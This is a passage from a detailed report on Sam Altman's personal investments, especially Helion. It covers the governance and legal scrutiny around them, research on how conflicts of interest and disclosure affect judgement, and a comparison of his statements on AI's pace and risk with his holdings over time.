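| Helion power agreement, 2024 | Covered | Uncertain, because a limited liability company then ran OpenAI's business | Only if OpenAI gave more than it got |
| Proposed $500 million investment in Helion | Not covered | No deal to challenge | No payment to tax |
| Helion power agreement, 2026 | Covered | Covered | Only if OpenAI gave more than it got |
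| Request that SoftBank back Helion | Not covered | Only if Altman misused his position at OpenAI | Probably not covered |

These rules are therefore least likely to reveal the two dealings that look worst for Altman, the proposed investment and the approach to SoftBank.

### Federal officials and public speech

Officials in the US executive branch face a much stricter rule. A criminal statute, 18 U.S.C. 208, bars them from taking part personally and substantially in a particular government matter that affects their own finances. They have to sell the investment, stay out of the matter or obtain a waiver. Giving advice or a recommendation counts as taking part. The statute also covers the financial interests of an official's spouse and of any organisation the official serves as a director.

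By this standard, Altman could not have suggested Helion to OpenAI's board or vouched for it. Because he is a director of Merge, he would have had to stay out of OpenAI's investment in it whether or not he owned shares. His husband's investment in Stoke Space would have counted as his own.

The federal rule has gaps too. It doesn't apply to the president or members of Congress, and it exempts small holdings. Officials can also receive generous waivers, as David Sacks, a venture capitalist advising the White House on AI and cryptocurrency, did from the White House in 2025. The rule covers only a "particular matter", such as a contract or a regulation aimed at one industry, so it usually wouldn't cover an official's general views on how fast AI will advance.

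No law makes a private executive disclose their investments when they speak about the risks of AI. Altman broke no disclosure rule when he advised the Senate in 2023 without mentioning Helion. The House asks outside witnesses about federal grants and payments from foreign governments, but not about their shares. An executive who lied about demand for electricity to push up the price of a stock could be liable for securities fraud, but a sincere forecast is legal even if it favours the executive's own portfolio. Medical journals are stricter and generally expect authors to declare any financial interest related to the article.

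### Altman's dismissal and the unpublished policy

When OpenAI's directors dismissed Altman on 17 November 2023, they said only that he had not been "consistently candid" with them. They seem to have been referring partly to disclosure of his investments. According to Business Today, the *Journal* later reported that the directors were uneasy about how little they knew of his start-up portfolio. Some of those who voted to remove him thought the lack of disclosure made it impossible to judge how he might gain from deals he was pursuing for OpenAI. Toner's complaint that he had not told the board he owned the OpenAI Startup Fund fits this account.

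Altman's investments were one of several causes of his dismissal, and it is hard to say how much they contributed. After he returned, a committee of the new board hired the law firm WilmerHale to review the dismissal. The firm interviewed dozens of people and examined more than 30,000 documents. According to a summary OpenAI published in March 2024, the dismissal resulted from a breakdown of trust between Altman and the old board. WilmerHale found that the directors had been entitled to dismiss him but that his conduct "did not mandate removal".

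The summary rules out several other explanations: product safety or security, the pace of development, OpenAI's finances, and its statements to investors, customers or business partners. It doesn't mention Altman's outside investments at all, so it neither clears him of disclosing too little nor finds that he did. OpenAI announced a stronger conflict-of-interest policy on the same day, which suggests that the new directors thought the old one was inadequate.

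The board gave few details of the new policy, as Tong and Tiwary (2024) reported. It also created an audit committee to review potential conflicts involving directors and officers, including Altman, but OpenAI has never published the committee's rules. Outsiders don't know how large a stake must be before the policy applies, whether a spouse's shares count, or whether a recused executive may still propose a partner and negotiate with it.

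Since its founding, OpenAI had said in its tax filings that any member of the public could read its conflict-of-interest rules, according to OODA Loop's *OpenAI Quietly Scrapped a Promise to Disclose Key Documents to the Public*, a summary of a WIRED article. When WIRED asked for them in December 2023, a few weeks after Altman's return, OpenAI refused. A spokesperson said that the practice had changed in 2022 and that OpenAI now followed the industry norm of keeping internal documents private, according to Contxto's *OpenAI Reverses Transparency Pledge, Denies Access to Key Documents* (2024). Private companies do commonly follow that norm, but few have a chief executive with a portfolio like Altman's, and publishing the policy would have revealed no trade secrets.

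A public S-1 would change this, because companies that file one must describe how they review and approve related-party transactions.

### The House committee and the attorneys general

James Comer, a Kentucky Republican who chairs the House Oversight Committee, wrote to Altman on 8 May 2026. He said the committee was investigating whether investments made with nonprofits' money were artificially inflating the value of companies in which the nonprofits' insiders held shares. He set a deadline of 22 May for a briefing from OpenAI's chief legal officer or another suitable official, every document since 2015 about the audit committee, and all current and past conflict-of-interest policies for directors and officers.

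The committee's letter does not ask Altman himself to testify, although The Decoder's *Sam Altman's personal investments face political scrutiny ahead of OpenAI's planned IPO* reported that the committee had demanded his testimony. The letter was not a subpoena, so OpenAI could legally have declined. Wieder's *Oversight chair seeks information from OpenAI's Sam Altman about potential financial conflicts* reported that the company did not immediately respond to a request for comment. OpenAI has published no reply since, and no subpoena, hearing or report appears to have followed. The current Congress ends in January 2027, and the committee would then have to decide whether to resume the inquiry.

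Comer's theory fits the Helion proposal only loosely. Most of the $500 million would presumably have come from OpenAI's investors and customers rather than charitable donors, though the OpenAI Foundation would have borne part of any loss through its shares. Comer also wrote that OpenAI's board had asked Altman to step down because it knew so little about his investments, but that was only one of the contributing causes.

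Ten Republican state attorneys general wrote to the SEC on 12 May, asking it to scrutinise OpenAI's filings especially closely. Montana led the group, which also included Alabama, Arkansas, Florida, Idaho, Iowa, Louisiana, Nebraska, Oklahoma and West Virginia (West Virginia Attorney General, *Attorney General McCuskey, coalition of AGs urge SEC to review OpenAI*). They accused Altman of "a history of self-dealing and serious conflicts of interest". They also wanted to know more about his dismissal in 2023 and how OpenAI would prevent future conflicts.

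The attorneys general argued that state pension funds would be "forced buyers" of OpenAI stock, according to Bloomberg Law's *State Legal Leaders Seek SEC Probe of OpenAI's Public Offering* (2026). Many pension funds track a stock index, so they have to buy a company's shares once it joins that index, even if they have concerns about its chief executive. OpenAI did not immediately comment on the letter.

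The pension argument is sound in principle, but the sums are small. If OpenAI had made the Helion investment and lost every dollar, the loss would have been about 0.06% of its $852 billion valuation. A pension fund with $100 million in OpenAI shares would have lost about $59,000. Investors have more to fear from what repeated self-dealing would imply about the company's management, or from a scandal that forced its chief executive out.

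The attorneys general may also expect too much of the SEC. They wrote that the agency must not let Altman's apparent misconduct continue once OpenAI is public, but the SEC's main job in reviewing an S-1 is to make sure a company tells investors the truth. If OpenAI fully disclosed a conflict, the SEC generally could not block the offering just because it disliked the arrangement.

OpenAI's main public answer came from Taylor, who testified on 11 May that Altman had been "forthright" and "proactive and transparent" about his other companies. Infinity Compliance's *Sam Altman's Business Dealings Under GOP Scrutiny Ahead of OpenAI's IPO*, a repost of a *Journal* article, includes this testimony. It is useful evidence about what the current board knew, but Taylor joined only when Altman returned in November 2023, so he had no first-hand experience as a director of what Altman told the previous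 board.

On 26 May, after the trial, a coalition of AI watchdog groups asked California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, to investigate OpenAI leaders' investments in Cerebras, according to Hoodline's *OpenAI Bosses Face Sacramento Heat Over Cerebras Chip Ties* (2026). Altman's and Brockman's Cerebras shares are worth very little compared with the rest of their fortunes, so they are one of the weaker examples the groups could have picked. The Economic Security Project, a campaign group, claims more broadly that OpenAI's charitable assets may be enriching its private investors and that the company withheld important facts when it sought Bonta's approval for its restructuring. Bonta has more direct power over these questions than Comer or the SEC, but he has not announced an investigation into them.

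OpenAI has also received a subpoena from several states, but it concerns the safety of ChatGPT's users, not Altman's investments. OpenAI told the Associated Press that it would respond "constructively".

### The confidential S-1

OpenAI announced on 8 June that it had confidentially submitted a draft S-1 to the SEC. It had not decided when to list and said that "it may be a while", according to OpenAI's *Confidential submission of draft S-1 to the SEC* (2026). SEC staff comment on such drafts privately, and the company must publish its filing at least 15 days before it starts marketing the shares to investors. Until the filing is public, the attorneys general can't check whether OpenAI has disclosed what they asked for.

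*Sam Altman confirms OpenAI won't go public this year* (Ma, 2026) reports that Altman said in September that the listing would be "not 2026", and that it would be ill-advised now with "everything happening with safety". The delay also keeps OpenAI's list of related-party transactions private for longer, though no evidence suggests that this was Altman's reason. OpenAI also had a commercial motive to wait, since SpaceX's shares had jumped when it listed in June but tumbled soon after.

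### What the Musk trial decided

After a three-week trial in Oakland, the nine jurors deliberated for two hours and found on 18 May that Musk had missed the three-year deadline for bringing his claims. The verdict was advisory, but Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers adopted it the same day, according to the Associated Press's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026). She dismissed the claims of breach of charitable trust and unjust enrichment as untimely, along with a related claim against Microsoft.

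The court made no finding on whether Altman had engaged in self-dealing. The verdict form covered only the deadline, The Decoder (2026) reported. Even a ruling on the merits might not have settled that question, because the claims were mainly about whether OpenAI's founders had betrayed a charity by building a business on it. In his complaint, Musk did accuse Altman of steering OpenAI towards companies he partly owned, but the jury could have ruled for either side without deciding whether the Helion agreements were fair.

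Both sides have reason to overstate the result. OpenAI won, but on a point that did not settle any questions about Altman's conduct towards Helion. Musk wrote afterwards that Altman and Brockman had enriched themselves by "stealing a charity" and that the only question was when, but no jury or judge has found that they did so.

Musk said he would appeal to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states. His appeal would be difficult because appeals courts rarely overturn findings of fact, and when he should have known about his claims is largely a question of fact. Fortune reported that the judge said there was "a substantial amount of evidence" for the jury's finding and that she had been ready to dismiss the case on the spot. No ruling on an appeal has become public. If Musk won an appeal, the likely result would be further proceedings on his claims rather than a finding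 against Altman.

### Who is pressing the charges

Most of the people pursuing Altman over his conflicts of interest have interests of their own. Musk owns a competitor of OpenAI. Comer supported Musk's work at the Department of Government Efficiency, a federal cost-cutting effort whose targets included nonprofits accused of fraud. Both Republican letters went out during Musk's trial. Critics of Musk told the *Journal* that he and other rivals of OpenAI were trying to turn regulators and the public against it.

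There are also reasons to doubt that the letters were a favour to Musk. The *Journal* noted that Altman is an ally of President Trump too, and attorneys general have an ordinary duty to protect their states' pension funds. About a week before the attorneys general wrote, SOC Investment Group made a similar request about Musk's own company, SpaceX. It asked the SEC to examine SpaceX's filings carefully because it doubted that the company's financial figures were reliable.

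The accusers' motives matter less than their evidence, which is mostly not new. Comer and the attorneys general both relied on the *Journal*'s April article, so their letters don't corroborate it and add little to the evidence. The trial added more, because it produced an exhibit listing Altman's holdings and Altman had to answer questions about them under oath.

### Where recusal works and where it doesn't

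Recusal works best for a vote on the terms of a particular deal, because the board can identify the decision, the executive can leave the room, and somebody else can decide. Whoever decides has to know about the conflict, have no similar interest and be free to say no. OpenAI's refusal to invest in Helion suggests that its staff were free enough to do so in that case.

Recusal is less effective against an executive's power to suggest partners. Even if OpenAI barred Altman from recommending Helion, as the government's rule would, an employee comparing energy suppliers could still guess which one he preferred.

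Conflicts of interest over strategy are even harder to manage. Suppose the head of an AI lab owns 30% of a power company that expects to supply all the lab's electricity, and the lab is deciding whether to build one gigawatt of data centres or five. One gigawatt of data centres running at full power all year uses 8.76 million megawatt-hours. At a hypothetical $60 per megawatt-hour, the power company would sell $526 million of electricity a year to the smaller project and $2.6 billion to the larger.

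The chief executive argues successfully for a five-gigawatt project, then recuses himself while his colleagues negotiate the price down to $50 a megawatt-hour. The lower price saves the lab $438 million a year, but the power company still sells $1.7 billion a year more electricity than it would have sold to the smaller project at the full price. The recusal is genuine, but it covers only the price, which affects the power company's revenue less than the size of the project does.

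A board can't sensibly excuse its chief executive from deciding how much to build, because that is a large part of the job. It could instead require him to sell the conflicting investment, though a stake as large as Altman's in Helion would be hard to sell at a good price. A blind trust, in which an independent manager controls investments without telling the owner what they are, would do little good when the owner knows that the main asset is a block of hard-to-sell private shares. Altman could keep his shares and make a binding commitment to give away any gains above their present value, which would remove most of his financial motive at no cost to Helion.

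Recusal can't resolve a conflict of interest when an executive speaks in public. Altman can recuse himself from an OpenAI vote on a contract, but not from an interview about how much electricity AI will need. His remaining options are to sell the holding, give up the gains or disclose the holding to the audience, and the law currently leaves that choice to him.

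## What research shows about side interests and judgement

Disclosing a holding helps listeners only if the holding might affect the speaker's judgement and they know how to allow for that effect. Psychologists have tested both points in experiments on ordinary people, using small sums of money. Accounting researchers have studied executives, but they looked at companies' deals with insiders rather than executives' public statements.

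### What taking a side does to judgement

Babcock and Loewenstein (1997), in *Explaining Bargaining Impasse*, review experiments about a motorcyclist suing a driver after an accident. They and their colleagues randomly assigned each person to be the plaintiff or the defendant. Both sides read the same case file, guessed what a judge would award, and then tried to settle. Accurate guesses earned a small bonus. Plaintiffs expected a larger award than defendants did. When people learned their role before reading the file, 28% of pairs failed to settle, compared with 6% when they learned it afterwards.

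Everyone had a side by the time they bargained, so the difference must come from how they read the file. Babcock and Loewenstein concluded that people give more weight to information that helps them. Altman first invested in Helion before OpenAI existed, which is one of the better points in his favour, but it also means he has read nearly everything about AI's need for electricity while owning part of a power company.

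Babcock and Loewenstein also found the bias in real pay negotiations between teachers' unions and school boards in Pennsylvania. However, negotiators may exaggerate on purpose, in which case the bias would be only in what they say.

Moore, Tanlu and Bazerman (2010), in *Conflict of interest and the intrusion of bias*, tested whether conflicts of interest affect people's private judgement as well as the advice they give. They put 112 people into groups of four, with a buyer, a seller and an agent for each, to negotiate the sale of a company. After advising their clients, the agents wrote down a valuation that only the experimenter would see. They earned an extra $3 if it was within $3 million of the $14 million estimated by a panel of accounting and finance professors.

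Sellers' agents privately valued the company at $17.6 million on average, and buyers' agents at $9.8 million. The gap is about 1.2 standard deviations, which is large for a psychology experiment. The agents knew that taking a side had influenced them, but not by how much. Buyers' agents thought it had lowered their valuations by about $130,000, but their average was $4.2 million below the professors' figure. An executive's sincere assurance that a holding has little effect on his views is therefore weak evidence.

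Money did not seem to cause the bias. Some agents received a flat fee, some a cut of the result, and some the chance of more work from their client, and these arrangements made no significant difference to the private valuations. If the same is true of AI executives, selling their shares would solve only part of the problem. In that case, Altman's years as Helion's chairman may have affected his judgement as much as his shares did, and a seat on Merge's board could bias him even if he owns none of the company.

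The experiment was small, with only about nine agents for each combination of role and pay, and it was a poor test of large sums. Agents whose pay depended on the price earned 50 cents for every $1 million they moved it, so the whole gap between the two sides was worth less than $4 to them. The result can't show that a stake of $1.7 billion has no effect. It is also unclear how a billionaire would differ from a student, since a billionaire may care less about another million dollars and more about being proved right.

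Moore and colleagues also tested 139 professional auditors, nine of whom later withdrew their answers. The auditors judged five ambiguous sets of accounts. They approved 29% of them when told that the company had hired them and 21% when told that they worked for an outside investor. They had recently come from Arthur Andersen, which collapsed after the Enron scandal, and their consent forms mentioned auditor bias, so they were presumably alert to the risk of bias.

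The auditors are the closest match for the OpenAI employees who assessed Helion while working for a man who owned almost a third of it. An eight-point rise in approvals is worrying, but auditors who worked for the company still rejected most of the accounts, just as OpenAI's staff doubted the Helion proposal.

### Whether disclosure helps the listener

Loewenstein, Cain and Sah write in *The Limits of Transparency* that virtually all policies on conflicts of interest rely on disclosure. Cain's doctoral dissertation, *The Dirt on Coming Clean*, describes two experiments, conducted with George Loewenstein and Don Moore, in which disclosure made matters worse.

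The first experiment used 147 students and six jars of coins. Advisers examined each jar closely and suggested its value to listeners. The listeners saw the jar for about ten seconds from three feet away and earned more for accurate estimates. Some advisers earned more if the listener guessed too high. The jars held $18.16 on average. Advisers with this incentive suggested $20.16 when listeners did not know about it and $24.16 when they did.

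Most people underestimated the value of the jars, so inflated advice sometimes pushed listeners towards the truth. Cain and his colleagues avoided this problem in a second experiment, in which 261 people estimated the sale prices of four real houses in Pittsburgh, which averaged about $190,000. Advisers had better information than listeners and had to write out any disclosure by hand.

| What the adviser was paid for | Disclosed to listener | Average advice | Listener's average estimate | Listener's pay per house |
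|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate estimates | No | $204,331 | $202,529 | $1.86 |
| Accurate estimates | Yes | $204,640 | $203,835 | $1.86 |
| High estimates | No | $236,138 | $221,209 | $1.37 |
| High estimates | Yes | $255,394 | $229,605 | $0.87 |

Disclosing the conflict of interest led advisers to raise their suggestions by about $19,000. Listeners discounted the advice more heavily, but not by enough to offset the increase. Their pay fell by more than a third, a statistically significant drop. Their average estimate also rose, but that could be due to chance.

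Cain suggests two reasons why advisers exaggerate more after a disclosure. They may expect the listener to discount their advice and try to compensate in advance, or they may feel less guilty because the listener has been warned. *When Sunlight Fails to Disinfect* (Cain, Loewenstein and Moore, 2011) reports further experiments on both mechanisms, and also reports that listeners corrected for bias better when they saw biased and unbiased advice side by side.

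Unlike an executive testifying to the Senate, these advisers were anonymous and had no public reputation to protect. Their listeners also couldn't consult anyone else, whereas a senator can call other witnesses. Cain warns against concluding that disclosure is generally harmful, and expects it to help experienced listeners who know how much to discount the advice. Professional investors reading OpenAI's S-1 should therefore benefit more from a list of Altman's holdings than someone watching him on television.

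Later research on disclosure is divided. In *Keeping a Clean Reputation*, Deck and Tracy used the coin-jar task again but gave advisers reputations to protect. They concluded that compulsory disclosure can still make things worse, and that it may be unnecessary when advisers compete for clients. Competition is less likely to keep AI executives honest about the industry as a whole, because the heads of rival labs mostly gain from the same buildout and their forecasts can take years to check.

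Cain and Banker (2020), in *Do Conflict of Interest Disclosures Facilitate Public Trust?*, acknowledge that some experiments found benefits from disclosure, and argue that disclosure works best when the experiment makes it unrealistically clear that the adviser is lying. Cain has his own earlier results to defend, but the argument is good. An executive who has owned the shares for years probably believes his own forecast, so he gives the audience no such clue.

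People can find a number hard to ignore even when they know that someone wants to mislead them. Cain and Moore asked 112 students to estimate quantities such as the population of the United States, after showing them an answer that was 50% too high or too low. Some students were also warned that the person who supplied the figure wanted them to answer too high, or too low. The suggested figures strongly influenced the students' answers, and the warnings made no significant difference. A forecast that AI will need a very large number of gigawatts could influence an audience in the same way, even if they know about the speaker's investment in Helion.

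### Insiders' deals and company value

Listed companies that do business with their own insiders tend to be worth less. Kohlbeck and Mayhew (2010), in *Valuation of firms that disclose related party transactions*, examined companies in the 2001 S&P 1500, an index of American companies of all sizes. Companies that disclosed such deals had significantly lower valuations and marginally lower subsequent returns than those that did not.

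The deals may not be the cause, because badly run companies may make more of them. El-Helaly gives a similar warning about much of this research in *Related-party transactions*, a review of studies published up to 2017. A later study by Kohlbeck and Mayhew linked insiders' deals to companies having to correct their accounts, but Jorgensen and Morley (2017), in *Discussion of “are related party transactions red flags?”*, questioned how far it could establish causes or apply elsewhere. El-Helaly also notes that most of the research concerns Asian companies, which often have a controlling shareholder. The research is therefore more relevant to Musk at SpaceX than to Altman at OpenAI.

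Investors can value founders highly and still dislike their side deals. Kohlbeck, Lee and colleagues (2023) found that founder-led family firms trade at a premium, which shrinks when the firms disclose deals with insiders (*Do related party transactions affect family firm valuations?*).

The timing of insiders' deals with their company seems to matter more than whether such deals exist. Ryngaert and Thomas (2012), in *Not All Related Party Transactions (RPTs) Are the Same*, studied 234 small and mid-sized American companies and found no significant link between the total volume of these deals and either profitability or valuation. Deals that began before the other party became an insider, such as purchases from a supplier whose owner later joined the board, were harmless on average, and companies with more of them had higher valuations. Deals that began after the other party became an insider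 were associated with lower profits and a greater risk of financial distress. Share prices also fell when companies first disclosed these later deals.

This makes sense because an insider may be able to influence both the choice of supplier and the terms, while an outsider has to win the contract on merit.

Ryngaert and Thomas classify deals by when the business began, so the age of Altman's Helion investment does not put it in the harmless group. OpenAI signed its first agreement with Helion in 2024, when Altman had been OpenAI's chief executive for five years. On their definition, the agreement belongs with the deals that went badly. Meta's purchases from Scale AI fit the harmless group better, since Meta was a customer before it hired Wang, although any new contract signed since then would not.

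An old investment can also become a much bigger conflict without the executive doing anything. In 2015, a promise from OpenAI to buy electricity would have been worth almost nothing to Helion, but by 2026 Helion could use such a promise to raise money. The date of Altman's investment is good evidence of his motive for buying the shares, but weak evidence of how he would handle a deal made ten years later.

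Ryngaert and Thomas's results are a reason to examine a late deal more closely, but none of this shows that the Helion agreements were bad for OpenAI. Their results are averages for listed companies much smaller than OpenAI, and some of those companies may have turned to insiders because they were already in trouble and nobody else would deal with them.

Strong boards seem to limit the damage from insiders' deals with their own companies. *Narcissism, Related-Party Transactions, and the Limits of Disclosure* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2026), by four academics, reports a study of S&P 1500 companies from 2011 to 2022 that scored chief executives for narcissism by how prominent their photographs were in the annual report and how far their pay exceeded that of the next-best-paid executive. Insiders' deals were associated with better performance under chief executives with low scores and worse performance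 under those with high scores, but strong board oversight weakened the harmful effect. The scoring method would not work for Altman, whose salary is tiny and whose company publishes no annual report to shareholders. But the finding about boards suggests that the independence of OpenAI's directors matters at least as much as what they disclose.

Disclosure appears to work better in studies of companies than in laboratory experiments. In 2006 the SEC began requiring listed companies to describe their policies on deals with insiders. *Economic Consequences of Corporate Governance Disclosure* (2019) found that such deals became less common after the rule, and that the decline was associated with higher company valuations and a lower cost of raising money. The effects were stronger at companies with little outside monitoring.

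The two sets of results are compatible because Cain's advisers couldn't get rid of their conflict, whereas a company can drop a deal it would be embarrassed to explain. Publishing OpenAI's conflict-of-interest policy might therefore improve its choice of deals even if no outsider could judge them correctly. However, some of the decline after 2006 may have been evasion. Cain notes that people sometimes rearrange their affairs, even at a cost, to avoid disclosure.

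### Forecasts by people in AI

No known study isolates the effect of AI executives' outside holdings on their judgement. The closest evidence comes from surveys that compare forecasts by people in different jobs.

*The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) collected forecasts from 339 experts in industry, universities and policy. Leaders of frontier labs had predicted AI at or above human level between 2026 and 2029, and most of the panel expected slower progress. The panel's forecasts give little support to the idea that money explains this difference. Panel members from industry, who included technical staff at frontier labs and presumably owned more AI shares than the others, made much the same forecasts as the economists and policy specialists. This is only weak evidence against a financial bias, because Murphy and colleagues grouped people by occupation,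 not by what they owned.

Lab leaders may also know more than other forecasters. 80,000 Hours' *Shrinking AGI timelines* lists their knowledge of the next generation of AI as the main strength of their forecasts. This advantage is limited because, as Redwood Research's *How useful is the information you get* notes, employees see private information only from their own company. People who already expect rapid progress are also more likely to start an AI lab or buy shares in its suppliers, so executives with large holdings would make bolder forecasts than other people even if the holdings did not influence them.

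The bolder forecasts may also be right. A lab leader who disagreed with the panel in 2025 may simply have been the better forecaster.

A convincing study would follow people whose holdings changed for reasons unrelated to their opinions. When someone has to sell AI shares to take a government job, for example, researchers could compare their forecasts before and after the sale with those of colleagues who kept their shares. There are probably too few such cases among AI executives for a statistical test, and the new job itself could also change a person's forecasts.

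Statements about risk are harder to study than estimates of the price of a house or the value of a jar of coins. Researchers could check the estimates of Cain's listeners against a known answer, but nobody can yet do that for an executive's estimate of the chance that AI causes a catastrophe. Researchers can compare the executive's estimate with what the same person said before acquiring the holding, or with what people in similar jobs say if they have no such holding.

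## Whether the holdings match what executives say about pace and risk

Altman warned about AI before OpenAI existed and has spoken about it often since. Over the same years, his stake in Helion grew from a small early investment to one worth billions of dollars. The table lists his statements alongside his holdings at the time.

| Date | What Altman said or sought | What he had at stake |
|---|---|---|
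| February and March 2015 | Superhuman AI is "probably the greatest threat to the continued existence of humanity" | A first investment in Helion, made in 2014 or 2015 |
| February 2023 | The safest course is "short timelines and slow takeoff speeds" | $375 million put into Helion in 2021, small stakes in chip companies, and the chair at Helion and Oklo |
| May 2023 | The most capable AI needs "high amounts of energy", and the US should license powerful models | The same, and Microsoft became Helion's first customer that month |
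| January 2024 | AI needs an energy breakthrough, which "motivates us to go invest more in fusion" | The same, and Oklo was about to list through his SPAC |
| February 2024 | Reportedly sought trillions of dollars to expand chip production | The same |
| May 2025 | The cost of AI "will converge to the cost of energy" | About $1.7 billion in Helion; he had left Oklo's chair in April |
| September 2026 | "We need to pace the frontier" | About $4.7 billion in Helion |
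| November 2026 | Superintelligence needs limits, but it is "imperative" to keep building smarter AI | The same |

### From the 2015 posts to the 2025 testimony

*Machine intelligence*, a pair of blog posts from 2015, is still the bleakest thing Altman has published. He argued that a superhuman AI could wipe people out without being evil, because its goal might require the resources they use. He wanted a new government agency, regular demonstrations to regulators of what companies' systems could do, and perhaps a rule that a person must approve each step when software improves itself. He thanked Dario Amodei, who later founded Anthropic, for reading the drafts. A commenter on *Sam Altman's 2015 blog posts Machine Intelligence*, a copy on the forum LessWrong, said that Altman had no financial stake in advanced AI when he wrote them. That is nearly right, but Galef (2015), in *Sam Altman Investing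 in ‘AI Safety Research’*, reported that June that he had recently backed a company doing AI safety research. Alarm about AI would have helped the company, but it was one of many start-ups he was funding.

In *Planning for AGI and beyond*, published in February 2023, Altman argued that AGI should arrive early but that the takeoff, the move from AGI to much more powerful systems, should be slow. Part of his reasoning was that if AGI arrives after another decade of building data centres, its developers can immediately run it on an enormous stock of unused hardware, which AI researchers call a compute overhang, and its abilities may jump. If it arrives early, a shortage of chips holds it back and people have time to adapt.

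A year later, the *Wall Street Journal* reported that Altman was trying to raise as much as $7 trillion to expand chip production. Lovely's *Sam Altman's Chip Ambitions Undercut OpenAI's Safety Strategy* contrasts this plan with the 2023 essay, arguing that someone who fears an overhang should not be trying to massively expand the chip supply. Altman could answer that an overhang consists of idle hardware, and that OpenAI would use the new chips as they were made. That would address the sudden jump, but he would have to give up the idea that scarce chips would slow progress. His chip holdings are a poor explanation for the change, since his Cerebras shares were worth a few million dollars at most. OpenAI's demand for computing power explains it much better.

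Altman's remarks in Davos, the Swiss resort where the World Economic Forum meets, fit his portfolio most closely. He said that future AI would use far more electricity than people expected and that "there's no way to get there without a breakthrough". He named fusion and cheaper solar power and storage, and said he wished the world would embrace fission. The message suited Helion, the fusion company in his portfolio, especially well, and many investors were in the audience.

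The forecast now looks wrong. *Sam Altman Says He's Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast* (Landymore, 2026) mentions that by December 2026 AI had produced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, one of the most famous problems in mathematics. No fusion plant had sold any electricity by then. Altman may have had in mind something that needed even more power, but if he was wrong, the error favored Helion. A single error like this is only weak evidence of bias, because plenty of people with no energy shares have also overestimated how much electricity computers would need.

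Matches between statements and holdings are easy to find in a portfolio of several hundred companies. At Davos, Sam Altman praised fusion, fission and solar power. He had money in Helion (fusion) and Oklo (fission), and his backing of Exowatt, a solar start-up, became public soon afterward. If he had praised batteries or geothermal wells, someone could probably have found a holding for those too. A match means more when the holding is large and the statement is unusual, which is truer of his remarks on fusion than of his remarks on energy in general.

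In May 2025 Altman told the Senate Commerce Committee that robots would eventually make chips and data centres cheap, so the cost of AI would fall to the cost of the electricity it uses. The argument is economically reasonable, and if it is right, owners of plants that produce cheap power would profit greatly.

### What each explanation predicts

If Altman's holdings shape what he says, his statements should change after his holdings do. He would have become more insistent about electricity once he had invested $375 million in Helion, and less willing to see AI slowed once that stake was worth billions. He would also favour the technologies he has invested in over their rivals.

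An executive may instead have invested because of what he already believed. In that case, he should have held those opinions by the time he bought the shares, and they should not change much when the shares rise or fall in value.

OpenAI's own needs could also explain Altman's statements, because the company has to find electricity, chips, money and friendly regulators regardless of what he owns. If those needs are the reason, his message should change when the company's circumstances do, and heads of other labs who own no power companies should say much the same.

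The dates are some evidence that Altman invested out of conviction. In 2014, Y Combinator, which he then ran, published a list of technologies it wanted start-ups to work on, with energy and AI both near the top, so he was interested in both before he had much money in either. But he also made his first Helion investment around then, so the record shows no long period in which he held the belief without owning shares.

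Altman still feared AI after his large investment in Helion, and he seems to have had no difficulty combining that fear with enthusiasm for the company. In May 2023 he backed a public statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war, according to *Sam Altman and other technologists warn* (Bove, 2023). An investor who wanted only to protect demand for electricity would hardly have volunteered for that. But in the same month he told the audience at a Stripe conference that they "should be excited" about Helion, and Mollman quotes him explaining there that AI and fusion would help each other.

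OpenAI's needs best explain the change in Altman's views on licensing. In May 2023 he asked senators for an agency that would license powerful models. Two years later, when Senator Ted Cruz asked about a European-style requirement for government approval in advance, Altman said it would be "disastrous". Nothing in his portfolio explains the change. He chaired Helion on both occasions, and his interest in it gave him the same incentive each time. But OpenAI's position had changed a great deal. In 2023 it was far ahead, and a licence would have been a bigger obstacle to the companies behind it. By 2025 it had strong rivals, some of them Chinese, and the White House disliked regulation. Altman could fairly say that the two answers are compatible, because his 2023 proposal covered only the most capable models and Cruz was describing something heavier, but his tone had completely reversed.

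### Executives with other portfolios

Anthropic's July 2025 report *Build AI in America* estimated that the American AI industry would need at least 50 gigawatts of electric capacity by 2028. None of Anthropic's leaders has a reported stake in an energy company. An executive can therefore call for a vast increase in power supply without owning part of Helion, and Altman's job is enough to explain most of what he has said on the subject.

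The comparison does not rule out a smaller effect of Altman's shares on his opinions. Anthropic asked mainly for faster permits and grid connections, so that companies could build power plants of known types within three years. Altman said at Davos that the world needed a breakthrough. Any effect would more likely appear in his emphasis on fusion, where he differs from Anthropic, than in his belief that AI needs power.

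Anthropic isn't neutral either, because every lab gets cheaper electricity if other people build more power stations than are needed. The International Energy Agency, an organisation of mostly rich countries, provides a better check because it neither sells nor buys much power. In April 2025 it projected that the world's data centres would use about 945 terawatt-hours in 2030, an average of about 108 gigawatts and more than double their use in 2024. This supports the executives on the direction of demand but is hard to reconcile with their largest figures. *Meet the power broker of the AI age* (Goldman, 2025) reports that OpenAI alone had committed to about 30 gigawatts of computing capacity by late 2025. The Helion agreement later gave OpenAI rights to as much as 50 gigawatts from a single supplier.

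Goldman's article profiles Brockman, who ran that expansion and had been pressing for more computing power since 2017. Lisa Su, the chief executive of the chip maker AMD, described his "maniacal focus" on having enough of it. He had also put millions of dollars of his own money into Leading the Future, a political fund that supports candidates who favour deregulation and faster AI deployment. He would gain from faster building both as a large shareholder in OpenAI and as an investor in several of its suppliers.

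Brockman's case therefore can't separate the explanations by itself, but comparing it with Altman's helps. Altman's fortune is mostly in Helion, while Brockman's is mostly in OpenAI, yet the two men say nearly the same thing about the need for more chips and power. They probably have some reason in common other than their portfolios, and they share an employer and a set of beliefs about what larger models can do.

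Brockman also told an OpenAI event that it would be great if the market woke up to the demand "we're really very loudly trying to say is coming", and that he would love not to have to work out how to build energy supply. By this account, OpenAI talks up demand partly so that others will build the power stations. It would have that motive even if neither man owned any shares.

### Musk and the 2023 pause letter

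Musk incorporated X.AI Corp., the company that became xAI, in Nevada on 9 March 2023. Later that month he joined other signatories of an open letter from the Future of Life Institute, a charity concerned with catastrophic risks, in asking every lab to stop training models more powerful than GPT-4, which OpenAI had just released, for at least six months. Musk's company had no model, so a pause would not have set him back and would have given him half a year to hire staff and buy chips. xAI released its first chatbot, Grok, that November.

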